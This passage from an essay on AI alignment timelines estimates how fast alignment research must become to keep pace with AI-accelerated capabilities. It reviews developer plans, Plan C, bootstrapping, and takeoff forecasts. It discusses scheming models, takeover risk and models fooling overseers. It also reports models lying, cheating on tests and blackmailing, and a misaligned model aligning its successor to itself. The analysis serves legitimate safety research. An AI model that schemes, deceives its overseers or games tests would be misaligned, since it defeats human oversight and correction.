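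Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, replied with a less reassuring version of the analogy. He imagined a nonprofit that gets ten thousand copies of each new hire, all thinking 50 times as fast as everyone else, and puts some of them in charge of vetting the next hires. One bad choice could change the whole organisation before its founders understood what had happened. Shah mildly disagreed that the speed makes a huge difference, since some companies and governments already have a hundred times as many employees as others.

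In practice the two disagree most about A. Shah thinks several of today's methods, including AI-assisted supervision and the study of models' inner workings, could scale quite far. If he is right, less work remains and a matching speedup might be enough. He also rejects the demand for a detailed roadmap. He says his own approach might be to keep forecasting capabilities and risks some way ahead, work out how to address them, and repeat, which is why he gives no total for the work or the time. But at each step people still have to deal with the next set of risks before the systems that pose them arrive, and the steps get shorter as capabilities research speeds up.

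### What each developer has put on record

| Developer | Stated speedup | Stated deadline or date | Stated share of resources | Left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023–2024 | None | Core problems of aligning superintelligence solved by mid-2027; team dissolved in May 2024 | 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023 | How much work remained (A); how fast the automated researcher would be |
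| OpenAI, 2025–2026 | None for alignment research | Research intern by September 2026, which OpenAI says it met; automated AI researcher by March 2028 | No percentage | A; how long the window stays open after March 2028; the length of any delay (D) |
| Anthropic | None for alignment research; reportedly a capabilities speedup (C) of 2 as a policy threshold | Automation of top research teams plausible from early 2027; no dated alignment goal | "A substantial fraction" of efforts, on AI risks in general | A; who would secure the "extra year or two" (D) that Amodei wants |
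| Google DeepMind | No number; safety work could match the acceleration of capabilities | Powerful AI plausible by 2030 | None | A and K, which decide whether matching is enough; D |

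## What speedups do independent plans and essays ask for?

Independent writers have proposed more numbers for the plan than the developers have, ranging from 2x to more than 100x. The low numbers mark the point at which AI becomes useful enough that a careful developer should change what it does, while the high ones describe how much research the writer hopes to get from AI after that. A 3x threshold is therefore not an estimate of the speedup needed to solve alignment.

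### What the 2x and 3x figures measure

The lowest figure comes from a plan that circulated among AI safety researchers in mid-2024. *Have we already lost?* (April 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, reconstructed it. People would first gain time, mainly by getting companies to promise to stop building more capable models if tests found dangerous abilities. A less popular option was for a careful company to win the race by many months. Companies would then build AI that was powerful, but not too powerful, and learn to get useful research out of it. Finally, people would turn that research into technical and political solutions before superintelligence arrived.

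The figure of 2x to 3x belongs to the middle step. The methods for aligning or controlling the AI could be improvised, and they only had to work on models that could, for example, double or triple research productivity. Nobody had to show that they would work on much stronger systems. The figure therefore describes the capability of the models the methods had to handle. The author doesn't claim that tripling research productivity would be enough to finish the job, and thinks that people put the least effort into working out the last step, where many hoped to "wing it". One commenter objected that this had been the plan of Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, and not of the whole field.

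"Research productivity" is also ambiguous, because it could mean a speedup or a labour multiplier. With no extra chips, tripling labour gives a speedup of only 1.7x at a = 0.5 or 2.4x at a = 0.8.

Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, used a 3x speedup as a dividing line in his January 2025 essay *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*. He meant that AI agents would make AI software research three times as fast as it was with 2024 systems. He guessed that overall AI progress would then be about 1.5 times as fast, which means a C of 1.5 in the formula. He chose three "for concreteness" and called it fairly arbitrary.

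Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen chose a similar starting point in the alignment roadmap for *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. AI reaches their first threshold when it more than triples the labour going into AI research, or when it does virtually everything that a fairly senior research engineer at an AI company did in early 2025, excluding work that couldn't be done remotely.

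Clymer's threshold and the roadmap's may describe much the same AI, although Clymer's is a speedup of software research and the roadmap's is a labour multiplier. Kwa converted a 2.8-fold increase in researchers' output, just under the roadmap's threshold, into a 1.5x speedup of overall progress, the same figure Clymer guessed. Kwa used Anthropic's coding figures, so at least one company may already be close to having such AI.

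### What Clymer's developer does before and after 3x

Clymer wrote his plan for an imaginary company called Magma, whose only aim is to prevent a takeover by AI or by a small group of people using it. Magma starts 2025 within a few months of the frontier. Clymer assumed that AI would be able to automate AI research by early 2028 at the latest, and that vastly superhuman AI might follow within a year. He also assumed that Magma doesn't know how hard alignment will be.

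Until the 3x threshold, Magma builds more capable AI about as fast as it can. Its safety spending slows it by no more than about 5%, and most of that spending prepares for later systems instead of reducing the risks of current ones. Clymer prioritized warning people about the danger, preparing to have AI do safety research, and developing security strong enough to stop well-funded states from stealing the company's models.

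Clymer admitted that this sounds reckless, but argued that going fast does little harm at this stage, because the AI is too weak to cause an extreme catastrophe and competitors wouldn't slow down even if Magma did. Going fast also brings in money, influence and more capable AI to help with the research. As AI improves, each further advance adds more risk and benefits Magma less, because checking the AI's work starts to limit how much of it people can use.

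In the formula, if Magma hurries in the early period and reaches the threshold a year sooner, researchers lose a year in which they could have reduced A. But at ten times today's pace, they could do a year's worth of today's alignment work in about five weeks. Magma therefore gains from hurrying early if doing so lets it slow down later by more than five weeks, provided that AI does make alignment research ten times as fast and that the hurry doesn't make everyone else go faster too.

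After the threshold, Clymer expected that Magma should slow down substantially at some point, but he found it hard to say when. He gave three rules for choosing where to head:

- If a coordinated pause looks achievable, Magma should always choose it. He had in mind a pause of more than about four months.
- If there's no prospect of a pause and Magma is unlikely to fall decisively behind, it should work towards AI that can take over both AI development and safety research from its staff.
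- If Magma is likely to fall decisively behind, it should drop out of the race and spend far more on safety. Clymer called this "self-destruction". It frees chips and staff for alignment research, and the sacrifice might persuade governments that Magma's warnings are sincere.

He was tentative about the last two rules. One reader of the essay guessed that if the leading developer shut down after a dangerous incident and called on the others to stop, there was perhaps a 15% chance that they would listen. The same reader expected everyone to ignore a developer that was already behind. This weakens the case for the third rule, under which only companies that are losing would shut down and call on the others to stop. Those companies could still give their safety research to the leader, so dropping out might reduce the leader's A even if it did not extend the window.

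### Plan C

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap is the most detailed of these plans, although they describe it as a very rough draft that readers should treat as research notes. It focuses on a situation they call Plan C, in which a responsible company is in the lead but a competitor will overtake it within 1 to 12 months if it stops. Unlike in Plan A, the American and Chinese governments have not agreed to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The responsible company's leaders will make major sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, but they lean towards going ahead and will take a large risk of AI takeover to improve their chance of winning.

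The company goes through four phases.

1. **Preparation** has already begun and lasts until AI triples research labour. Until then, AI is too weak to pose a major existential risk directly, or to transform safety research.
2. **Mitigation and elicitation** begins at that threshold. The company keeps making its AI more capable while limiting the harm it could do and getting as much safety work out of it as possible. Scheming is now a serious worry.
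3. **The pause** begins when AI has enough general ability for people to hand over to it, if only they could trust it. At a minimum, it has to be able to automate AI research and the continuing work on safety. The company stops increasing general capability and uses most of its lead to make the AI trustworthy and better at safety research.
4. **Post-handoff** comes last, with AI systems making the strategic decisions too. They need some of the lead to be left, because they may have to stay ahead of less careful competitors while keeping each new generation aligned.

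The preparation therefore ends at the 3x labour multiplier. By the time of the pause, AI research will probably be going much faster. Larsen's 80% range for the speedup at the pause is 5x to 100x, and he called himself "pretty uncertain". Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what AI will be bad at. Handoff may require AI that is good at conceptual research with results that are hard to check. If AI learns this skill last, capabilities research could speed up enormously before AI is fit for handoff. Greenblatt's estimate for safety research is far lower, averaging about 3x between the first threshold and the point where AI multiplies AI research labour by 15.

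Plan C makes up for the short time partly by aiming, as Carlsmith does, for an AI that people can trust to continue the research. This makes A smaller, perhaps much smaller, but only because the plan postpones the hardest work until people can no longer easily correct a mistake.

Alternatively, the company could try to emulate human brains on computers, so that people could think at the speed of AI and wouldn't have to trust it. The roadmap very tentatively estimates that this would take three to five years from the arrival of fairly powerful AI, with a huge amount of AI labour and possibly trillions of dollars. It calls the idea almost hopeless in Plan C, where the lead is a year at most.

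Greenblatt and Larsen write of Plan C that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover", because the company doesn't have enough time or resources to make its AI very safe. They recommend the plan as a way to make good use of a bad position, in which waiting is also dangerous. They expect real companies to do worse. They guess that companies will race past the thresholds and then hand off too late, keeping people nominally in charge after events have become too fast for them to follow. So although Plan C starts at 3x and has up to a year's lead, it isn't evidence that 3x and a year are enough.

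### A hundred years of research in one

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn asked what a company should do if it expected to build human-level AI by 2027 and would accept a delay of no more than three months. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming. He called the post low-effort and its suggestions far from sufficient, and he wanted to prompt others to publish better plans.

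In his median timeline, an AI can replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027, and AI companies have between ten thousand and a million automated researchers in 2028. By 2030, billions of AI systems with superhuman general abilities work in every part of society. The first and last of these milestones are perhaps three years apart. He also assumed that alignment research would make no major breakthrough and governments would agree to no major treaty before the window opened, so most of the difficult work would remain to be done.

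At a minimum, Hobbhahn wanted the company's models to be secure against theft by the time AI could replace a top researcher, and the first AI that greatly sped up alignment research (by 10x, for example) not to be scheming successfully by then. The company would then use this AI largely for alignment and other safety work, and he imagined it doing 100 years of human safety research in less than a year.

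These two figures are far apart, since a century of progress takes ten years at 10x. Perhaps he expected the AI to become much more productive over the year, or perhaps "100 years of human AI safety research" means one person working for 100 years, which a field of a hundred people matches in a year without any AI. The more natural reading is a century of progress by the whole field, which requires an average speedup of more than 100x. With no extra chips, that would take 10,000 times the labour at a = 0.5, or about 320 times at a = 0.8. Moving most of the company's chips to alignment would lower those multipliers, which may be why he wanted the AI to do little else.

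The value of the three-month delay depends heavily on the speedup. It would allow two and a half years' worth of research at 10x and 25 years' worth at 100x.

Some readers thought Hobbhahn had set the minimum too high. One supported most of his proposals but doubted that disaster was very likely if a company left any of them out, or that a minimal plan needed most of the world's computing power to go to alignment research. Hobbhahn replied that he should have said that without these measures, the risk would clearly be higher than he thinks humanity should accept. His "minimum" is therefore the least that would make the risk tolerable to him, and someone with a different tolerance would ask for a different speedup. Another reader pointed out that the plan leaves out almost everything governments might do. If they stepped in, the developer might have much longer than three months.

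Clymer gave a more modest illustration in the same month. He wrote that if AI made safety research ten times as fast for eight months, people would get six years of research done in that time, though the exact figure is closer to seven. He used this to argue that people should prepare to use AI labour, since most of the progress might come in those few months. He didn't claim that six years of research would be enough.

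### Would any of these speedups be enough?

| Plan | Figure | What it multiplies | What the figure is for | Time the plan allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mid-2024 plan, in *Have we already lost?* | 2x to 3x | Research productivity | How capable a model the safety methods must handle | However much people could buy |
| Clymer, January 2025 | 3x | Speed of AI software research | When to start thinking about slowing down | Perhaps a year from automated AI research to vastly superhuman AI |
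| Clymer, January 2025 | 10x | Speed of safety research | An illustration of what AI might supply | Eight months |
| Hobbhahn, January 2025 | 10x | Speed of any research | An example of the first AI that must not be scheming | At most three months' delay |
| Hobbhahn, January 2025 | More than 100x, on the natural reading | Speed of safety research | What he hopes to get from that AI | Less than a year |
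| Plan C, July 2026 | 3x | Labour in AI research | When preparation ends | A lead of 1 to 12 months |

The low figures can be roughly tested on the earlier worked example, which has ten years of alignment work and three years of capability progress. Suppose that AI at the 3x threshold makes alignment research three times as fast, which is generous because the 3x in Plan C applies only to labour. If capability progress goes 1.5 times as fast, as Clymer guessed, the window lasts two years without a delay, and researchers finish six of the ten years of work. If the company could use all of a twelve-month lead to delay, researchers would finish nine.

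That calculation holds AI capability at its first-day level, but none of these writers expects it to stay there. If capability progress averaged 5x over the window, three years' worth would take about seven months. To fit ten years of alignment research into those seven months plus a twelve-month lead, the research would have to go 6.3 times as fast. With a one-month lead, it would have to go almost 15 times as fast. Clymer's 10x for eight months would fall short of ten years of work, which would require 15x over the same period.

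A 3x speedup could be enough if much less work remained. With no delay and capability progress at 1.5x, it would cover up to six years of work. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved could therefore treat the 3x threshold as roughly the required speedup. But Clymer's Magma doesn't know how hard the problem is, and Plan C says its company will probably run out of time. The 3x threshold was chosen because it is about where AI labour begins to matter.

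The mid-2024 plan relied on a low speedup and a long time to use it, and its author is now less confident that there will be enough time. According to the second post of *Have we already lost?* (2026), voluntary commitments by individual companies now seem unlikely to hold. Anthropic, which pioneered them, has loosened its own, and other companies' policies were mostly weaker to begin with. The author also thinks AI is advancing fast enough that nobody can rule out almost complete automation of coding by 2028. The more ambitious research programmes, which might have reduced A before the window opened, haven't produced major results.

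Some things have gone better than the author expected. Improvised, experimental alignment work is in better shape, and Anthropic looks more likely to gain and keep a lead, which could replace some of the time that the commitments were supposed to provide. The author still answers no to the question in the title. The plan could only ever plausibly rely on a modest speedup if it also had a long delay. In the worked example, with capability progress at 1.5x, the required speedup is 5x without a delay and 3.3x with a one-year delay, which is just above what people hoped for in 2024.

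## How much alignment work would have to be done?

The results so far mostly assume that ten years of alignment work remain. That number, A in the formula, is the least certain input, and nobody has a good estimate of it. Forecasters can at least extrapolate capabilities from years of benchmark scores. Alignment researchers most want to know whether a powerful model would do serious harm if it had the chance, but they can't safely give it the chance. As Bowkis and colleagues explain, they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results carry over. At any given moment, most of the field's findings could be right or most could be wrong, and researchers might be unable to tell which. So they don't know how much of the work they have done or how much is left.

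A also depends on how much risk people will accept. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Anyone who shares that estimate and would accept that risk can set A to zero. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks companies must make AI systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from sources such as nuclear reactors, which would mean that nearly all the work remains to be done.

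### What counts as finishing?

The least ambitious goal is to align the next model, which is only slightly stronger than the current one. Bowkis and colleagues take this to mean producing a well-calibrated estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming. If that model will do alignment research too, people also need to know whether they can check its work well enough to assess the model after it.

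Making an AI fit for handoff is harder. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny say the AI must not be scheming and should be about as good as top human experts at safety research and strategy, including on conceptual problems where people can't check the answer. It also has to stay aligned through the equivalent of decades of human work, while it reflects and learns more about its situation. They guess that most of the difficulty is in getting an AI that can safely match top experts for a month or so, because such an AI could help extend that period to a decade.

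The most ambitious goal is for people to solve alignment for superintelligence directly, doing all the work themselves. Carlsmith used to judge the difficulty of alignment by asking how hard this would be, but now thinks that was the wrong question. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, takes the same view in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He accepts that aligning superintelligence might be extremely difficult, but he still aims to build a trustworthy automated researcher about as good as human researchers, as he did at OpenAI.

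How much work people save by handing alignment research to AIs depends on how much of the difficulty comes early. Carlsmith acknowledges that safely automating top-level alignment research might involve almost all of the core challenge of aligning superintelligence. He doubts it, because he expects superintelligence to create many new problems. If he is right, the AI researchers would have to solve those problems under the same time pressure. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* lists three things that could still let them succeed after a handoff: an alignment method with low enough overhead for competitors to adopt, a decisive lead, or some way of stopping competitors through regulation or sabotage. Handing over the work reduces the part of A that people have to finish, but the AIs still have to finish the rest by a deadline.

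### The bootstrapping argument

If each generation of AI can align the next, people only have to align the first. Adrià Garriga-Alonso makes this argument in the comments under *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He is a researcher who left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He compares the argument to mathematical induction, where you prove every case by proving the first and showing that each case implies the next.

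His first case is Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that he considers already aligned. He gives two reasons why an aligned model could align its successor. It can monitor a successor that is only slightly smarter, and the successor will be less smart than its overseer for most of its training. Developers can therefore instil good values early and then only have to preserve them. He also cites an experiment in which people with little expertise, helped by AI, managed to supervise a stronger misaligned model.

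If he is right, people have already finished their part of A, but AI still has to do the rest on time. Carlsmith says in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* that his condition on the two feedback loops has to hold "at all stages", so a high average speedup over the window isn't enough. Research done in the last month, however good, comes too late for a model that went wrong in the second month.

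Suppose the worked example's three years of capability progress consist of six generations, each six months apart at today's pace. If aligning each generation also takes six months of work at today's pace, A is three years and alignment research only has to keep up with capabilities research. But as capabilities research speeds up, there is less time to align each generation. At 2x there are three months, and at 12x there are two weeks, including whatever time people need to decide whether they believe the results.

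Now suppose that each generation takes 50% more alignment work than the one before. The total comes to a little over ten years, and the sixth generation accounts for almost four of them. Alignment research has to go about 3.5 times as fast as capabilities research over the whole window, and 7.6 times as fast for the sixth generation.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic and wrote the post, does expect the steps to get harder. He replied to Garriga-Alonso that AI progress is smooth but exponential, so the gap in intelligence between one model and the next keeps growing. Another commenter, who had worked on an index that combines many benchmark results, objected that this depends on the units, since the logarithm of an exponential curve is a straight line, and that the index has risen roughly linearly over time. Hubinger conceded that measurement is tricky but pointed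 to the exponential growth in AI revenue. I doubt revenue or benchmark scores can settle this, since neither tracks how much work it takes to align the next model.

### Do errors accumulate?

A chain of generations fails if any one of them is misaligned. If each of ten generations had a 95% chance of being aligned, independently of the others, the chain would have about a 60% chance of succeeding, or about 90% if each generation's chance were 99%. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) modelled such chains using games between AI models and found that oversight succeeded less often as the overseen systems got stronger.

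Bowkis and colleagues worry more about errors that nobody notices, which can arise even if no AI is scheming. Training on human feedback rewards research that looks right to people, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Some won't resemble human mistakes. For instance, an AI might give a test for scheming a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it.

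Copies of one model also tend to share blind spots. If five tests each miss a scheming model 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If the errors all come from one shared flaw, all five will miss it 20% of the time, so four of the tests add nothing. Faster research doesn't reduce A much if it mostly produces more evidence with the same flaw.

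Greenblatt and Stastny hope that errors will shrink instead. If the first AI that people defer to is aligned, wise and competent enough, it will make its successors more so. They call this condition the "Basin of Good Deference". They are fairly confident that something like it exists, but unsure how hard it is to reach. Staying in it could take negligible work, or ten times as much effort as capabilities research. That comparison is similar to the ratio A/K, but it measures effort instead of years.

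They tentatively give the AI an over 90% chance of managing the remaining risks if it has a good start and a lead of perhaps one month. They also suggest that top-expert-level AI might run more than 30 times as fast as people. At 30x, a month would give the AI two and a half years of thinking time, well short of decades. Their optimism therefore depends on little work remaining, many copies sharing it, or the AI gaining more time, which they expect it to try to do. It also depends on the good start, and undetected errors could make a bad start look good.

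### The "no retries" objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a lack of time is a smaller problem than a lack of retries. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a companion page to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humanity probably wouldn't have much trouble with a hundred years and unlimited retries. But it would very likely settle on a wrong answer, even with three hundred years, if it had no chance to see what happens when AI becomes radically smarter. Scientists usually abandon a wrong theory when the evidence forces them to, as when Galileo saw moons circling Jupiter and not the Earth. The decisive evidence against a wrong theory of superintelligence would be a hostile superintelligence, and nobody would survive to correct the theory.

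If Soares and Yudkowsky are right, no speedup is enough by itself. Research at 100x would fit three hundred years of work into three, but researchers would still reach the same wrong answer. This isn't a claim that A is enormous. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares calls it "flatly false" that he is pessimistic because he finds the problem extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level.

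Garriga-Alonso thinks people can fail many times and learn from it. Models are expensive to train and improve fairly slowly during training, and progress has been smooth, so he doesn't expect any single new model to gain a decisive advantage. Hubinger agrees that one model is unlikely to take over directly, but he thinks people could run out of retries earlier, because a misaligned model that helps design its successor could align it to itself and leave the takeover to a later generation. Garriga-Alonso answers that developers would have plenty of time to examine such a model with the help of the previous one.

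The objection is strongest against solving alignment for superintelligence in advance and weaker against bootstrapping, at least while AI is too weak to do irreparable harm, because people can survive a failure and, if they notice it, learn from it. But at some point a developer will build the first model that could take over, and all the evidence about how it will behave with that power will come from models that lacked it. Increasing capabilities in small steps narrows the gap between those models and the new one but doesn't close it. Hubinger wants to prepare by experimenting on "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned so that they know what a good test should find. These experiments give researchers some of the retries they would otherwise lack, provided that real misalignment resembles the artificial kind.

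### Has the work turned out easier than expected?

Leike thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable. Earlier in 2025 he wrote a worried internal memo at Anthropic because models trained heavily with reinforcement learning (trial and error) were lying and cheating on tests. He now says the memo "didn't age well". Anthropic measures alignment mainly with automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke misbehaviour and another judges the result. Its new models did much better on these audits between May and November 2025. Fairly simple additions to the training data almost eliminated one group of problems, which included blackmail.

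Leike calls the audits very imperfect but the best available measure. The test failures that Pistillo and colleagues later reported are a good reason to take that caveat seriously. Leike also reports little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria for success, despite considerable work on them in 2025. He says alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what today's models produce.

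Hubinger had made much the same point two months earlier, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025). He considers current models pretty well aligned, but says the misaligned ones found so far were easy to catch, partly because they wrote their bad intentions into their visible reasoning. He worries most about a danger that has barely arisen yet. Developers may train AI to pursue long-term goals in the real world, such as running a company, which would reward it for gathering resources and power. An AI with goals of its own might then scheme to protect them. In early 2024 he put the chance of this being catastrophic at 20–25%.

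Hubinger describes how hard the whole alignment problem might be using an older graph by his Anthropic colleague Chris Olah. Its levels run from trivial, through the steam engine and the Apollo programme, to P versus NP, an unsolved problem in computer science. If developers only have to remove easily detected bad behaviour, Hubinger places alignment at one of the two easiest levels. He thinks the Apollo level is still very possible, and describes his view as close to the one labelled "Anthropic" on the graph. The levels don't convert into years of work, but they show how wide a range of difficulty Anthropic's own researchers have considered.

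Leike and Hubinger both want AI to do most of the remaining research, and both say that nobody has yet had to oversee AI much smarter than people. They disagree about how much work this leaves for people. Leike expects gradual improvements to existing models to produce a trustworthy automated researcher in time to take on the hard part. Hubinger thinks the hard part may arrive while the research still needs a lot of human work, and that people might have to solve some of the hard problems just to align the automated researcher. If Hubinger is right, people have to start on those problems now, and a large speedup late in the window will be worth less.

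### How far the required speedup moves

The table uses one of the windows from the earlier worked example, 9.6 months including a six-month delay. Most of the values of A are illustrative.

| Alignment work needed (A) | Where the value comes from | Required speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Illustration: aligning only the next model | 0.6x |
| 3 years | Illustration: making an AI fit for handoff | 3.8x |
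| 10 years | Illustration, based loosely on Plan A's decade | 12.5x |
| 100 years | Yudkowsky and Soares: probably enough with unlimited retries | 125x |
| 300 years without retries | Yudkowsky and Soares: very likely not enough | No speedup is enough |

The 0.6x in the top row means that researchers could finish without help from AI, but they would have aligned only one model, and several more might arrive before the window closed. The ten-year value may understate the work done in Plan A, which Rodriguez and Cox describe as including "a cautious decade spent solving alignment", because researchers in that scenario have AI to help them. If AI tripled their pace on average, they would do thirty years' worth of work at today's pace, and fitting that into 9.6 months would take a speedup of 37.5x.

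If alignment takes a hundred years of work rather than six months, the required speedup is 200 times as large. The 9.6-month window would have to shrink to about a day and a half to raise the required speedup as much.

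## How quickly could faster capabilities research close the window?

A window of a day and a half is much shorter than recent forecasts imply, though in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought AI might plausibly go from human level to superintelligence within days or weeks. Forecasters have since built models from machine learning data, and their central estimates run from several months to a few years. They are estimating C in the formula, the capabilities speedup, for the period after AI takes over AI research.

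### The software loop

Eth and Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, explain how AI progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Once AI does all the research, it finds a better algorithm, which lets the company run more copies of the AI on the same chips or train a smarter one. This larger or smarter workforce finds the next improvement sooner. The main thing that could slow this loop is that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out.

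*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates how far and how fast this loop would run. The estimates depend heavily on r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software doubles when researchers double the total effort they have ever put in. Software has doubled when the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers, whether because the AI is cheaper to run or because it is more capable. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each doubling of effort then more than doubles the AI workforce that supplies the effort, and slows down if r is below 1.

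In their model, the time software takes to double changes like this:

**next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))**

Here p is the exponent on parallel AI labour. Under their middle assumptions p is 0.3, so twice as many copies make research about 23% faster. Each doubling then takes about 3% less time than the one before if r = 1.2, 14% less if r = 3.6, and 37% more if r = 0.4.

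Davidson and Houlden's median for r is 1.2, an estimate that goes some way beyond the evidence. They start with an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that training efficiency in computer vision doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They double this to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, and raise it to 4 to include later improvements such as fine-tuning and better prompts. They then cut it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because some past discoveries were easy only because nobody had yet worked with hardware on that scale. Finally, they subtract 0.5 because they expect returns to get worse by 2030.

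A median of 1.2 is just above the threshold, and any of these adjustments could move it below. Without the doubling for capability, for instance, the same steps give an r of about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first.

### From years of progress to months of window

The model also needs a starting speed. Davidson and Houlden imagine that a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 AI systems of the same ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies its research labour by 900. With compute fixed and a = 0.5, the earlier formula would give a 30x speedup, but they get 15x because they assume that copies working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. In an earlier survey, five AI researchers considered the same scenario and gave estimates from 2x to 20x for AI progress as a whole.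 Davidson and Houlden settle on 2x to 32x for software progress, with a median of 8x. They lowered their estimate partly because weaker AI will already have made some of the easiest gains.

Their last main input is how much more efficient software can become before no algorithm could get more out of the same chips. They estimate 6 to 16 factors of ten, or roughly 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. They get this by comparing AI training with human learning, which seems to need far less computation, and then guessing how much an ideal learner would improve on a human one. In the model, r falls steadily as software approaches the limit, so even an explosion that starts fast eventually slows.

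They assume that better software has supplied half of recent AI progress and more computing power the other half. They hold computing power constant, so an 8x speedup in software makes overall AI progress only four times as fast. At a steady 4x, three years of progress would take nine months. With the middle value of every input, their formula gives about eleven months, because software progress accelerates slightly and then slows. With r at 0.6 and the other inputs unchanged, the loop would take about fifteen months to deliver a year and a half of progress.

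The starting speed matters at least as much. Doubling it halves the time needed for any amount of progress, so three years of progress would take almost four years at a starting speed of 2x and under three months at 32x.

Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with values drawn from all these ranges and got the following approximate probabilities.

| Progress, in years at recent rates | Fits into one year | Fits into four months |
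|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 60% | 40% |
| At least 10 years | 20% | 10% |

These probabilities also apply to the length of the window if it opens when AI fully automates AI research and nobody adds a delay. If K is 3, as in the worked example, the window has a 60% chance of lasting less than a year and a 40% chance of lasting less than four months. Fitting ten years of alignment work into the window would require a speedup of more than 10x if it lasts less than a year, and more than 30x if it lasts less than four months. If K is 10, the chance of a window shorter than a year falls to 20%.

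Three years of progress separated GPT-2, which could barely keep a passage coherent, from the first ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Davidson and Houlden very roughly guess that it would take about six years of progress to get from the first full automation of AI research to an AI vastly better than the best human researchers. If K = 3, AI would become able to fool its overseers about halfway through those six years of progress.

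They assume that developers never pause to understand what the AI has done or to check that it is safe, which makes the window shorter than a careful company's would be. But they also assume that the company gets no more chips, which makes the window longer than it would probably be. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers. They conclude more broadly that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than 3x as fast as it has been and might exceed 10x, but won't reach 30x without a major change in how AI works.

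### AI 2027 and its revisions

The speedups in AI 2027 look far higher. The scenario's forecast, by Kokotajlo and Lifland, has four stages, and the earlier example of a rising multiplier covered only the step from the first to the second.

| Stage | Speedup of software research | Median time to the next stage for people working alone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5x | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
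| Superhuman AI researcher | 25x | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than any human one | 250x | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence, vastly better than people at every cognitive task | 2,000x | – | April 2028 |

The medians add up to 118 years of human research in about thirteen months, but the later ones are very uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for the 95-year step runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

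The 250x and 2,000x multipliers should not be used as C in the formula either. The human-only years in the table assume that nobody hires more researchers or buys more chips, whereas K counts years of progress at today's pace, with the numbers of researchers and chips both growing. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that going from a superhuman coder to a superintelligent AI researcher, which takes 23 human-only years, is equivalent to about six years of recent progress. AI 2027 fits this into eight months, so C is about 9. The whole path to superintelligence is perhaps ten years of recent progress in thirteen months, which is also about 9x. Davidson and Houlden's own model gives roughly a 20% chance of faster progress than that. The two forecasts are therefore much closer than the multipliers suggest.

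Forecasters call the period from automated coding to superintelligence "takeoff". In the median case, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has a slower takeoff than the AI 2027 forecast, which it replaced in December 2025. The model separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. Once AI writes code faster than a company can run experiments, better coding adds less and less, so any intelligence explosion has to come mostly from better taste.

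In the AI 2027 model, each doubling of the research speedup took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, if only taste improves, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. Each doubling takes less time than the last in 38% of simulations, and in 17% the times shrink at least as sharply as in AI 2027. The new model also lets the company's computing power grow, which contributes to takeoff even if improvements in taste can't sustain it. Overall, the model gives a 38% chance that takeoff is as fast as AI 2027's median of about a year.

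Lifland's personal forecast starts from the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff and is somewhat weaker than AI 2027's superhuman coder. He gave a 30% chance that superintelligence follows in under a year and a 60% chance that it follows in under three. Both probabilities are higher than the model's output with his own inputs, partly because the model leaves out AI speeding up chip design and production. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), he put his median at two years and his 80th percentile at about ten. He added that nobody had publicly studied how quickly AI's research taste improves as it gets more capable, although this is the most important number in his account of a fast explosion.

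Since mid-2026, as a result of the takeoff research for AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the model has also simulated the training runs that a company needs before it can use a software improvement in its leading AI. According to AI Futures Project, this makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. One of the three forecasters also gave a 25% chance that unforeseen steps that can't be hurried would stretch takeoff to at least six months. Lifland changed two inputs in the direction of faster takeoff, because an early evaluation suggested that research taste was improving faster than he had thought. All three now assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, so their windows include no deliberate delay.

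### Chips for experiments

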